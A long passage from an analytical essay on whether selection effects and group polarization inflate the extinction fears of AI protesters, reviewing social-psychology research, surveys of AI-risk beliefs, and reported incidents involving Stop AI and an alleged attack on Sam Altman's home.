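Their mean is 67.5%. If the two lowest leave, the mean of the other eight is 78%. If the next two follow, it's 86%. The only change is that four people stopped coming, but a journalist who visited before and after would report that the group had hardened, and would probably look for some event that had radicalised its members.

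Departures can also lower the average. If the two members at 95% leave instead, it falls to 61%. Stop AI's expulsion of Kirchner may have had a similar effect. Many people leave for reasons other than doubt. After the attack on Altman's home, one of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that some members were anxious about people associating them with it. Someone who leaves for that reason may be as sure about AI as anyone who stays.

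Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly anecdotal. He recalled a mailing list on which a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians left or fell silent, and the discussion then moved to the left. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems necessary, because each time the oddest member leaves, somebody more moderate becomes the odd one out. That is sensible advice for a group like Stop AI, where only the few remaining sceptics may be willing to voice doubts about a particular blockade.

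He also relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, according to the book, the believers became more committed and started looking for converts. The three psychologists attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Yudkowsky offered evaporative cooling as another explanation. One member had walked out as soon as the saucers failed to land, and Yudkowsky suspected that those who leave first are the ones who had been restraining the others.

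The book's story now looks false. A 2025 re-examination by Thomas Kelly, based on newly unsealed archives, found that Martin took back her prediction, her group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts stopped. The archives also show that the researchers interfered with the group they were supposed to be observing, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. There were earlier reasons for doubt. A comment below Yudkowsky's essay quotes a 2011 Slate article by Vaughan Bell, who wrote that none of the later studies of failed prophecies had found the expected surge in recruitment. Most groups made only small changes to their beliefs.

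The arithmetic of evaporative cooling still holds, since a group's average fervor rises when doubters leave, whatever happened in 1954. But the book was the best-known evidence that groups become more fervent after a shock, which is what evaporative cooling was meant to explain. Yudkowsky's other examples include the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975. The group still exists, but that doesn't show that the failed prediction made its members more fervent.

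This affects what to expect from AI activists who put dates on their forecasts. In 2025 Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. If 2028 ends without a catastrophe, current evidence suggests that the remaining protesters could just as easily quietly revise the date or stop coming as become more committed and recruit harder, which is what the textbook account in psychology would predict. A credible risk is also not a prophecy, so someone who gave it a 20% chance would have nothing to explain away.

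### What a protester can infer from being there

Suppose a woman arrested at a protest is 90% sure of catastrophe and learns that protest selects the most certain people. She doesn't have to lower her credence just because she is one of them, since she already knew she was at 90%. If certainty is all that separates her from the people who stayed at home, she learns from her arrest only that she is more certain than they are, which she could have learned by asking them.

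She does have to take that difference into account. Even among the leaders surveyed in February 2026, who have thought about the danger for years, her estimate of 90% would be near the top, far above the median of 25%. But a researcher at 90% who has never been near a blockade would face the same disagreement and have as much reason to worry about it.

If friends and free time are what separate her from the others, her arrest is not in itself a reason for her to discount her estimate of the risk from AI. There's no reason to expect retired people, or people whose housemates own a chain for protests, to overrate that risk. But conversations with her friends might have influenced what she believes before her friends influenced what she did, and that would be a reason to discount her estimate.

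The AI protester's arrest should lower her confidence that AI is dangerous only if people willing to break the law tend to judge danger poorly. They may, perhaps because the people who act on an alarming argument are the ones who are convinced by it before they have checked it. Neither McAdam's data nor the court records from London show whether this is true. Those who joined the sit-ins were wrong about white opinion, but that was a mistake about their chances of success, so it should first make the AI protester doubt that the blockade will work.

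Selection for certainty matters much more when she takes reassurance from how many people in the group agree with her. Suppose a protest group draws on people with the same range of credences as the leaders, and the nine leaders at 70% or above averaged 80%. The other fifty must then have averaged about 26%. If the nine were twice as likely as the rest to join, which is roughly the effect grievance had on the sit-ins, the group's average would be 40% instead of 34%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 61%. For the average to reach 75%, they would have to be about 55 times as likely.

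An effect of the usual size would leave a protest group only a little more alarmed than the people it recruits from. If everyone in the group is nevertheless at 90%, something stronger has happened. The recruits may have come from a much more alarmed population than the leaders, the doubters may have left, or the members may have talked each other up. In each case, she should be slow to treat their agreement as support for her own view. To find out what people like her think, she should include those who came to one meeting and never returned. In the example of the ten members, she should compare herself with the original 67.5%, even if everyone who still attends is at 80% or more.

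### The survey that would settle it

Interviewing people in jail can't settle what separated them from others who shared their fears, because the arrest, and perhaps weeks of praise or regret, may have changed their answers. According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, the main argument of McAdam's later book about the Mississippi volunteers is that Freedom Summer itself radicalised the northerners who went. Biggs ends his article by hoping that a sociologist will survey potential protesters first and then follow them.

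For AI, a researcher could start with everyone who signs up for a PauseAI or Stop AI event or attends a talk on AI risk. She would ask each person for the probability of extinction and, separately, of a takeover that people survive, each by a stated date. She would also ask how likely they think a blockade is to help or do harm, whether they have friends in the group, whether police have arrested them before, and what they would lose if arrested. After a year or two, she would record who had risked arrest and who had dropped out, then ask everyone the same questions again, including the dropouts.

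If those who went on to risk arrest had started with much higher credences than the rest, the filter would be real. If they had started with about the same credences but more friends in the group, McAdam's account would fit. If their credences had risen much more than the others' between the two rounds, that would suggest that the group or the experience of protest had changed their minds.

She should also test their judgment directly by having everyone forecast twenty or thirty events that will be decided within the year, some involving AI and some involving unrelated subjects such as elections or epidemics. If the future blockaders consistently overestimated the chance of bad outcomes, they would have their best reason yet to discount their fears about AI. There would be much less reason to suspect that they panic easily if they forecast as well as everybody else.

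The obstacle to such a survey is sample size. Suppose 30 people in the sample went on to risk arrest and 300 didn't, and that their probability estimates varied about as much as the leaders' did. The survey would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 percentage points, and would probably miss a gap of five. Finding even 30 would take several protests like the one in November, and protesters facing trial might not want their beliefs on file. But PauseAI and Stop AI could start without a sociologist. They would soon know more about this than anyone does now if they asked every newcomer to write down a probability at the first meeting and kept the forms of those who never came back.

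## How far discussion among the like-minded hardens belief

A group that recruits frightened people will be fearful even if its members never talk to each other. Part of the case for a large discount is that talking also makes them more certain, without teaching them anything new about AI. Psychologists have studied the general version of this claim since 1961. The evidence supports it well for people who meet only with their own side, but much less when organisers bring in opponents and good information. Two studies have measured something similar on AI risk, but not among protesters.

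### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961, James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups were less cautious than their members, contrary to the conventional wisdom that committees were more cautious. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes the experiment. Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to give the lowest chance of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. The students answered alone, then talked as a group until they agreed on an answer, and then answered alone again.

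Twelve of the thirteen groups settled on riskier advice than their members had given beforehand. Of the final private answers, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution and 45% had not changed. Psychologists called this the *risky shift*, but on other dilemmas, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, groups became more cautious after talking. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from a 2015 book by Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie, adds that Taiwanese participants shifted towards caution on many of the questions that made Americans bolder. In both countries, talking moved people further in the direction they already leaned, which was towards caution in Taiwan and towards risk in the United States.

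In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the pattern extended beyond risk. They had 140 French male students discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans (Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* also covers the experiment). The students already liked de Gaulle and had doubts about Americans, and both attitudes grew stronger after discussion. According to EBSCO's summary of the research, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that polarization is likely when a subject matters personally to the people discussing it, as AI risk does to people who believe it may soon kill them and their families.

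By 1976, when David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the experiments, psychologists were calling the pattern group polarization. The same year, Myers and Martin Kaplan published an experiment, described in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, in which groups of students judged defendants in traffic cases. Discussion made the students surer of guilt when the evidence was strong and surer of innocence when it was weak. They became more extreme in the direction the evidence pointed, and Sunstein and Hastie likewise say that a group leaning towards the right answer will get closer to it by polarizing. So evidence that talk has made protesters more certain would show only that the extra certainty came from something other than a new discovery about AI, not that they are wrong.

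### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The experiment most like an activists' meeting took place in Colorado, where 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day*). They came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The researchers first checked that the participants fitted their cities' reputations, then divided each city's participants into groups of about six.

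Each person recorded their views anonymously before and after the group discussed the three topics and tried to reach a joint decision on each.

On all three topics, the people from Boulder became more liberal and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. The groups' joint decisions and their members' private answers afterwards were both more extreme than the members' average had been before the discussion. Many groups had started with a good deal of disagreement, since a liberal city contains several views on affirmative action, but most of it disappeared. The opinions of many people in the two cities overlapped before the discussions, and far fewer did afterwards.

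People in the two cities moved in opposite directions under the same procedure, so the procedure can't have been pushing everyone to the left or the right. Their answers were anonymous, so they were not just trying to impress their neighbours. But the experiment was small, with 63 people in about ten groups. They gave their final answers straight after talking, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone still held the more extreme view a month later.

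The loss of disagreement may matter more to a protester than the shift in the average. If everyone in her group gives an estimate close to 90%, the agreement feels like confirmation. In Colorado, a single discussion produced much of this kind of agreement among people who had arrived disagreeing.

### Arguments, standing and confidence

Sunstein gives three reasons for group polarization, and the one-sided supply of arguments is the easiest to quantify. Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and ten equally good arguments that it won't. Each of six friends happens to know four of the alarming arguments and one of the reassuring ones. If every argument moves a person by 0.3 in log-odds, each friend starts with a 71% belief in catastrophe. After they share everything they know, each will know on average between nine and ten alarming arguments and fewer than five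 reassuring ones, which raises that belief to about 81%, while someone who knew all twenty arguments would be at 50%.

The six friends have believed only good arguments, but they mistakenly treat what the group knows as a fair sample of what there is to know. The mistake gets much worse if each friend shares her alarming arguments but keeps the reassuring one to herself, in which case they end up at about 93%. Twenty people who spoke freely would end up at only 59%, because most of the reassuring arguments would be shared.

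People also care about their standing in the group. Suppose someone considers herself more alert to the danger than most people and puts the risk at 70%. At her first meeting she finds that the others average 80%. She now looks complacent by comparison, so she moves to 85%. Conformity alone would have taken her only to 80%. In Sunstein's account, people want to be slightly further than average in the direction the group admires, and the average rises as they move. She may sincerely believe the new figure, because people want to see themselves this way as well as have others see them this way.

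Sunstein's last reason is that agreement makes people more confident. Someone who is unsure of her own judgment tends to stay near the middle in case she is wrong. When five people she respects agree with her, that doubt goes away. Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez found that talking to others increases people's confidence in their decisions but not the quality of those decisions.

Several experiments have tried to separate these explanations. In some, people learned what the others thought but heard no arguments, and they still shifted about half as far as people who had a discussion. This suggests that standing matters but doesn't prove it, since a person can sensibly treat other people's opinions as information.

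Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein ran a sharper test in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, putting people from two opposing camps into the same discussion in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps should have moved apart if people mainly wanted their own side's approval, but closer together if they were mainly persuaded by arguments, because each camp would hear arguments it had been missing. They moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The students converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where most had presumably already heard both sides.

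Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that arguments alone could explain polarization. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* is their reply to the critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that arguments mostly help people make a shift they already want to make for social reasons. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found that both arguments and social comparison contribute, with arguments usually having the larger effect. The studies he combined used many different scales, so his results can't show how many percentage points to subtract from someone's credence.

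Other experiments suggest that arguments alone don't explain polarization. Russell Spears and colleagues had students discuss political questions by computer, some in separate rooms and some facing each other. They reminded some students that they were members of a group and treated the others as individuals. Polarization was greatest among students in separate rooms who had been reminded of their group, and smallest among students in separate rooms who had been treated as individuals. Sunstein mentions other conditions that increase polarization, including liking the other members, a sense of common fate, and the presence of a rival group. Activists who face trial together after blocking the door of a company they consider deadly meet all three conditions.

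Repeating an opinion also makes it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who expressed their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. An activist who hands out leaflets every weekend and gives interviews after every blockade repeats her view far more often than any laboratory participant, so she could harden her own belief even if she talked only to strangers.

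If her view shifted because she heard a slanted set of arguments, she can look for the missing ones. But going through the arguments again won't help much if she shifted to keep her place among her friends.

### When talking makes people more moderate

Not every discussion polarizes people. In a *deliberative poll*, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, organisers invite a random sample of the public and assign them at random to small groups. Participants receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue with a moderator, and question panels of experts with different views. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and they fill in an anonymous questionnaire before and after.

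In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 of these events, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave 2,601 cases. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, slightly less often than it moved the other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.022 towards the middle, slightly less than the 0.025 that would result if five people in a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale in the same direction. Opinions converged in about 60% of cases, but only slightly.

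Individual results can be much larger. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that at one event, which Fishkin describes in a book, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, but changed their minds after learning that undocumented immigrants have low crime rates and pay a good deal in tax.

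Fishkin co-wrote *Deliberative Distortions*, and its findings reflect well on his format. Still, its sample is far larger than the Colorado experiment's, and it shows that discussion doesn't inevitably polarize people. It doesn't show that activists' meetings are harmless, because a random sample of citizens contains people on both sides, whereas everyone at a meeting to plan a blockade has already taken the same side. Luskin and colleagues expect ordinary conversations between like-minded people to polarize them, and say that studies of such conversations reveal little about properly organised ones. Studies of properly organised discussions likewise reveal little about ordinary conversations between like-minded people.

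A protest group could copy the balanced briefing by commissioning a fair summary of the best case against its forecast. Even one dissenter might help. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had done so. When one other person gave the right answer, these errors fell by three quarters. Having an ally presumably makes it easier to disagree in a meeting too, though Asch's subjects weren't discussing anything.

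### Attitudes and probabilities

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, such as how strongly a person supports a policy, rather than estimates of probability. A protester might go from supporting a ban on AGI to supporting it passionately while still thinking there is a 20% chance of extinction. That would be polarization, and it might well affect whether she chains a door shut, but it would give her no reason to lower her estimate.

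Lamm's *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, mostly in West Germany, in which groups discussed probability estimates, among other things. Sunstein and Hastie give a rule of thumb for groups that rate how likely something is from 0 to 8. A group whose median starts at 6 ("more probable than not") will usually end at 7 ("overwhelmingly likely"), and a group whose median starts at 3 will usually end at 2.

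The size of a move from 6 to 7 depends on what people take the two phrases to mean. The move is 1.6 in log-odds for someone who takes them to mean 65% and 90%, but only 0.6 for someone who takes them to mean 75% and 85%. The scale can't show which of these discounts applies.

Changes near the top of a scale are also hard to detect. A person who goes from 96% to 99.9% confidence has become far more certain (her log-odds rise by 3.7), yet on most scales she would be at the maximum both times. Ordinary questionnaires therefore can't track the confidence of people who are nearly certain, which is a serious problem for anyone who studies activists.

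Activists also differ from experimental subjects in how often they meet. Sunstein knew of no study in which the same group met repeatedly, though he suspected that repeated discussion could take people to positions none of them would have accepted at the start. Presumably the shifts shrink as the arguments run out and everyone learns where the others stand. He also notes that people who have thought a great deal about a question are the least likely to shift. But the groups that start out most extreme tend to shift the most, and a long-standing activist is both extreme and well read, so the laboratory evidence doesn't make clear how much she would shift.

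### Not hearing outsiders and not trusting them

When one-sided arguments have hardened a group's beliefs, letting members hear the other side often fails to help, for reasons the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). He distinguishes two situations that people tend to confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear outsiders. This can happen unintentionally, when people choose friends like themselves. In an *echo chamber*, members hear outsiders but have learned not to trust them.

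A good opposing argument is enough to burst a bubble, but an echo chamber can survive any number of them and may even grow stronger. If a leader has told her followers that critics in the industry's pay will call them hysterical, then each critic who does so confirms what she said. The followers may be reasoning quite well, given whom they trust. Nguyen therefore thinks that more facts won't free them, and that someone outside the group has to earn their trust first. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a prominent young white nationalist and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting him to Friday dinners.

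Sunstein and Hastie describe an experiment in which distrust seems to have made a correction backfire. The correction addressed former Alaska governor Sarah Palin's claim that a health care law would create "death panels". It made her politically knowledgeable supporters believe the claim *more*, although it worked on her opponents and on supporters who knew little about politics. This kind of backfire is probably rare. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire. A more common problem is that people ignore corrections.

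The San Francisco protesters can't be in much of a bubble. They stand outside the offices of people who disagree with them, live in a city full of engineers, and have heard from other AI safety advocates that blockades are a mistake. They could still be in an echo chamber if they distrust those people just for disagreeing. It is fair to give an OpenAI engineer's opinion less weight because she has a financial interest in staying calm. But when a protester calls an effective altruist a murderer from the stage, it suggests that disagreement alone is enough to lose the group's trust, though one person's outburst is weak evidence about the others.

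A protester could test herself by naming a few informed people who put the risk below 10% and whose judgment she respects on other matters. If she can't name any, she should ask why she lost respect for the informed people who give low estimates. Someone who stopped trusting a researcher because he had made bad predictions has a better reason than someone who stopped because he gave a low estimate. Many AI company employees could usefully try the same test with people who give high estimates.

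### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the beginning and the end (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

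Attendees estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies developed AI largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% afterwards. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those who had raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence.

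The people who changed most were those for whom the subject was new:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts is based on only two people who changed their minds, so it means very little. The argument-based explanation of polarization predicts the rest of the pattern, since newcomers have more arguments left to hear. But people rated their previous knowledge only after the event. Those who had just learned a lot might have concluded that they used to know very little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

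Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about AI risk were no more worried than people who had read a little. This is some evidence against the ideas that knowledge produces alarm and that alarm accumulates with exposure, at least among people who choose to attend an evening talk on the subject.

The audience listened to a speaker and didn't discuss the subject with each other, so the study doesn't test group polarization. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two authors, and people may have felt some pressure to answer as he hoped, even anonymously. But the study did measure belief in probabilities, which is rare. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of about 0.26 in log-odds. If every weekly meeting had that effect, a year of them would take someone from 50% to well above 99.99%. The small change among people who already knew the subject suggests that this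 doesn't happen, and that an activist's beliefs probably harden mostly early on.

### How unusual the audience was

The audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), where 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Taken at face value, the audience was 34 points above the researchers before the event and gained another six from it. The choice to attend would then explain far more of the audience's worry than anything Soares said.

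The comparison exaggerates the effect of that choice, because the surveys differ in other ways. Grace and colleagues did not ask researchers to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Someone might think that unimpeded development has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that there is a 60% chance governments will step in and cut the risk to 5%. She could consistently answer 50% in the Harvard survey and 23% in the researchers' survey. The researchers also typed in a number instead of choosing a range, and they answered in the autumn of 2023, more than two years and several generations of AI models earlier.

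Small changes in wording can change these estimates considerably. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about catastrophe from "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was 10%, twice the earlier 5%, even though this is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, so even the 5% comes from a partly self-selected group.

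Another question can be compared more directly because its wording was identical in every survey. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% of the audience agreed. Some of the difference between groups may reflect growing public concern between the surveys, but the gap between the audience and the other two groups was again much larger than the audience's three-point rise after the talk.

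### When the worried met the sceptical

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences, in what researchers call an *adversarial collaboration*. This is close to the opposite of an activists' meeting. The worried side, experts in AI and related fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), put it at 0.12%.

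In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither side moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI from a popular podcast, describes the collaboration as months of structured work that "still yielded little convergence". In both the podcast arguments and the collaboration, the two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts and much less over values.

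The two sides disagreed less about the long term. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over that period, including a collapse in human wellbeing as well as extinction, was 30%, and the worried side's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, and AI has advanced a great deal since the participants answered.

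Vinokur and Burnstein's students converged when they met their opponents, though least on familiar controversies. The forecasters didn't converge, and AI was a familiar controversy to the worried experts among them, who had been arguing about it for years and had little left to hear. That counts against the simplest case for a large discount, which is that alarmed people are alarmed only because nobody has told them the other side. It also limits the value of advising a protester to talk to a sceptic. She should still do it, but if she has been reading about AI for five years, one conversation probably won't move her much, whether or not she is right.

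Her opponents were equally stubborn, so the result doesn't show which side should have changed its estimate. But it is a useful comparison for someone who puts the risk at 90%, because the worried side had spent their careers on such risks, had heard the sceptics out, and still put the risk at 20%.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Those limits might apply less widely than they seem to, because the participants were forecasters and specialists, many of whom had a reputation tied to their view. A newer activist might behave more like the people at Harvard who had heard only a little, and move in whichever direction that evening's arguments favored.

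### Measuring a protest group

Nobody appears to have measured what members of a direct-action group believe before and after they talk to each other. A survey that followed newcomers for a year could show that they had grown more confident in their beliefs, but news about AI might have caused the change. To isolate the effect of talking, a researcher would have to randomly assign who talks to whom.

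A researcher could recruit activists from several groups and ask each for an exact probability of extinction by a stated date, so that a move from 96% to 99.9% would show. Some would then spend an evening discussing the danger with their own group. Others would spend it alone, reading a transcript of such a discussion. A third set would discuss the danger with an informed sceptic present. The activists would choose a sceptic they consider honest, since on Nguyen's account a critic they distrust would have no effect. Everyone would answer again the next morning and a month later.

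If people who only read the arguments shifted as far as those who discussed them, the arguments would explain the shift. If the discussion group shifted further, talking with like-minded people would account for the difference, and that part of their confidence would deserve the least weight. Measuring again after a month would show whether the change lasts. The researcher should also ask participants how likely a blockade is to help, because discussion could greatly raise their hopes of stopping AI without changing how much they fear it.

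Stop AI alone has too few members for this study. Judging by how many people at Harvard changed their estimates and by how much, the changes had a standard deviation of roughly 13 points. With that much variation, the researcher would need about 75 people in each of the three sets for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Because people in the same discussion influence each other, the study would need more than that. PauseAI's chapters could provide enough people, though their members obey the law and might respond differently from people who don't.

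## Whether small groups push their members further or hold them back

A protest group could make its members more certain that AI will kill everyone and still keep them from hurting anybody. This complicates advice for a protester whose friends have inflated her estimate of that risk. Seeing less of them is one remedy, but they may also be the people who would notice her drifting towards violence and talk her out of it. In that case, seeing less of them could be worse than leaving her estimate inflated.

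The evidence comes mainly from three cases: a Stop AI founder who allegedly turned on a colleague, a young man whom prosecutors accuse of attacking Sam Altman's home, and the Zizians, a group that police link to six deaths. Most of the serious claims about them come from police, prosecutors and former colleagues rather than from court verdicts.

### How a group could do either

In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko list twelve ways people move towards political violence. Several operate inside small groups, including the polarization that occurs when like-minded people talk to each other. Isolation strengthens this polarization, because people who depend on one small group for friendship and safety don't hear the other opinions about what is normal that they would get from a job, a family or a choir. Police pressure can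 drive off the least committed members and draw the rest closer together. Members may also compete for standing by being more radical than each other, and a group that argues about tactics may split.

The sociologist Donatella della Porta found much the same in Italy and West Germany, where small armed groups grew out of the left-wing protest movements of the late 1960s. In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), she describes activists who compete with rivals, fight with police and go underground. Once in hiding, they have to drop their outside friends, so they judge events only by what fellow members tell them. In her earlier work on 1,214 Italian left-wing militants, more than two-thirds had a friend in the underground organisation before they joined it. Many other young Italians presumably had such friends and stayed out, but they don't appear in that count.

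PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) makes the opposite argument, that people who fear for their future look for ways to act, and an organisation can offer them petitions, lobbying and lawful protest. The alternative, according to PauseAI, is desperate individuals "without community, without accountability and without anyone urging restraint". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, similarly told Goldman after the attack that she thought nonviolent organising mattered all the more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

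Both organisations were defending themselves when they said this, and neither offered data. But the argument is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the research on armed groups, which is mostly about people who had cut themselves off. PauseAI is describing an open organisation that publishes its rules and expels people who break them. A group like Stop AI is harder to judge because it is small and close-knit but also forbids violence and regularly deals with lawyers, reporters and police.

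### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner had often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and dogmatic. He talked a lot about the possibility that AI would kill his sister, and one older activist sometimes urged him to take a breath and tone things down.

By the autumn of 2025 Kirchner was losing influence over Stop AI, the group he had helped to found. Guido Reichstadter, the other founder, had left in August amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd. On 28 October the members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as their leader. Hall wanted the group to sound more hopeful and to spend less effort on frightening people, and he thinks this made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared.

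The account of what happened next comes mostly from Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn. They say that on Sunday 16 November, Kirchner quarrelled with the others about the wording of a message for a demonstration and walked out. Hall says that Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might buy, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall recalls that on Monday Kirchner was apologetic but also said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

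Members called the police that day to say they were concerned, but nothing came of the call. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, though he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on Thursday evening and did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. On Friday 21 November they found his West Oakland apartment unlocked and unoccupied, with his laptop and phone still there. They contacted the police again and warned the big AI companies.

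Shortly before 11 that morning, police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reports that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside and to remove their badges when they left, although its security team saw no sign of an active threat. Callers quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said in its public statement that it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner has not given his side. He was still missing when Goldman wrote about him in April 2026, and no one has reported that he attacked an AI company or its staff.

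If Hall and Kaufmyn's account is right, the group held back a member who was becoming dangerous by refusing him money, reporting him within a day and warning the people he might hurt. City Journal, which has no sympathy for the movement, argues that Stop AI's ideas gave a disaffected young man a moral reason for violence, but it also credits the group with alerting the police. In its view, almost everything needed to produce "a righteous assassin" was in place, except a circle of friends who would ignore the danger.

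The competition inside Stop AI was also the opposite of the kind McCauley and Moskalenko worry about. Nobody was gaining status by being more extreme than the founder. The members had just elected someone gentler, and the founder broke away.

The group's effect on Kirchner before that week is harder to determine. He had spent more than a year among people who routinely discussed the end of humanity, and Kaufmyn said he had "the weight of the world on his shoulders". His friends may have added to that burden, or they may be why he remained peaceful for as long as he did. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote that he felt responsible for not having seen that Kirchner might act out to this extent.

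Stop AI ended its statement by telling Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Kirchner's work on AI had to be over, and that it was inappropriate to promise victory on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees were afraid of him. The reader has a point about the promise of victory. But a man who feels betrayed and has vanished may be more likely to do something terrible if he thinks he has nobody to return to, so the rest of the message was probably wise.

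### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a firebomb at Altman's home on 10 April 2026, then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. The fire at the house was small, and nobody was hurt.

He had given an interview less than three months earlier. Reporters from Longview Investigations, who were making a podcast about AI, had found him on Stop AI's Discord server, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When one of the reporters messaged him privately, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He meant Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of a health insurer.

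In the interview itself he was more guarded. He said he got interested in politics through YouTube before his teens and later found videos of Yudkowsky and others who warn about AI. Their arguments made sense to him, and "most of the time didn't have very good responses from the other side". But he may have missed the best responses if the most capable opponents never made videos.

The interviewer asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary. Moreno-Gama paused for a long time and said "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, saying one person wouldn't make much difference.

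This is close to Yudkowsky's own argument against violence. If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama could state that argument in January and still turned to violence in April. One possible reason is that the argument depends on a forecast that one attack won't make a difference. Someone who expects imitators can persuade himself that it will. Law enforcement officials say Moreno-Gama carried a document showing that he hoped others would follow his example, and he had told Longview it was interesting how many people were able to excuse what Mangione did. A flat rule against violence doesn't depend on such a forecast, which is a point in favour of forbidding violence whatever a person believes.

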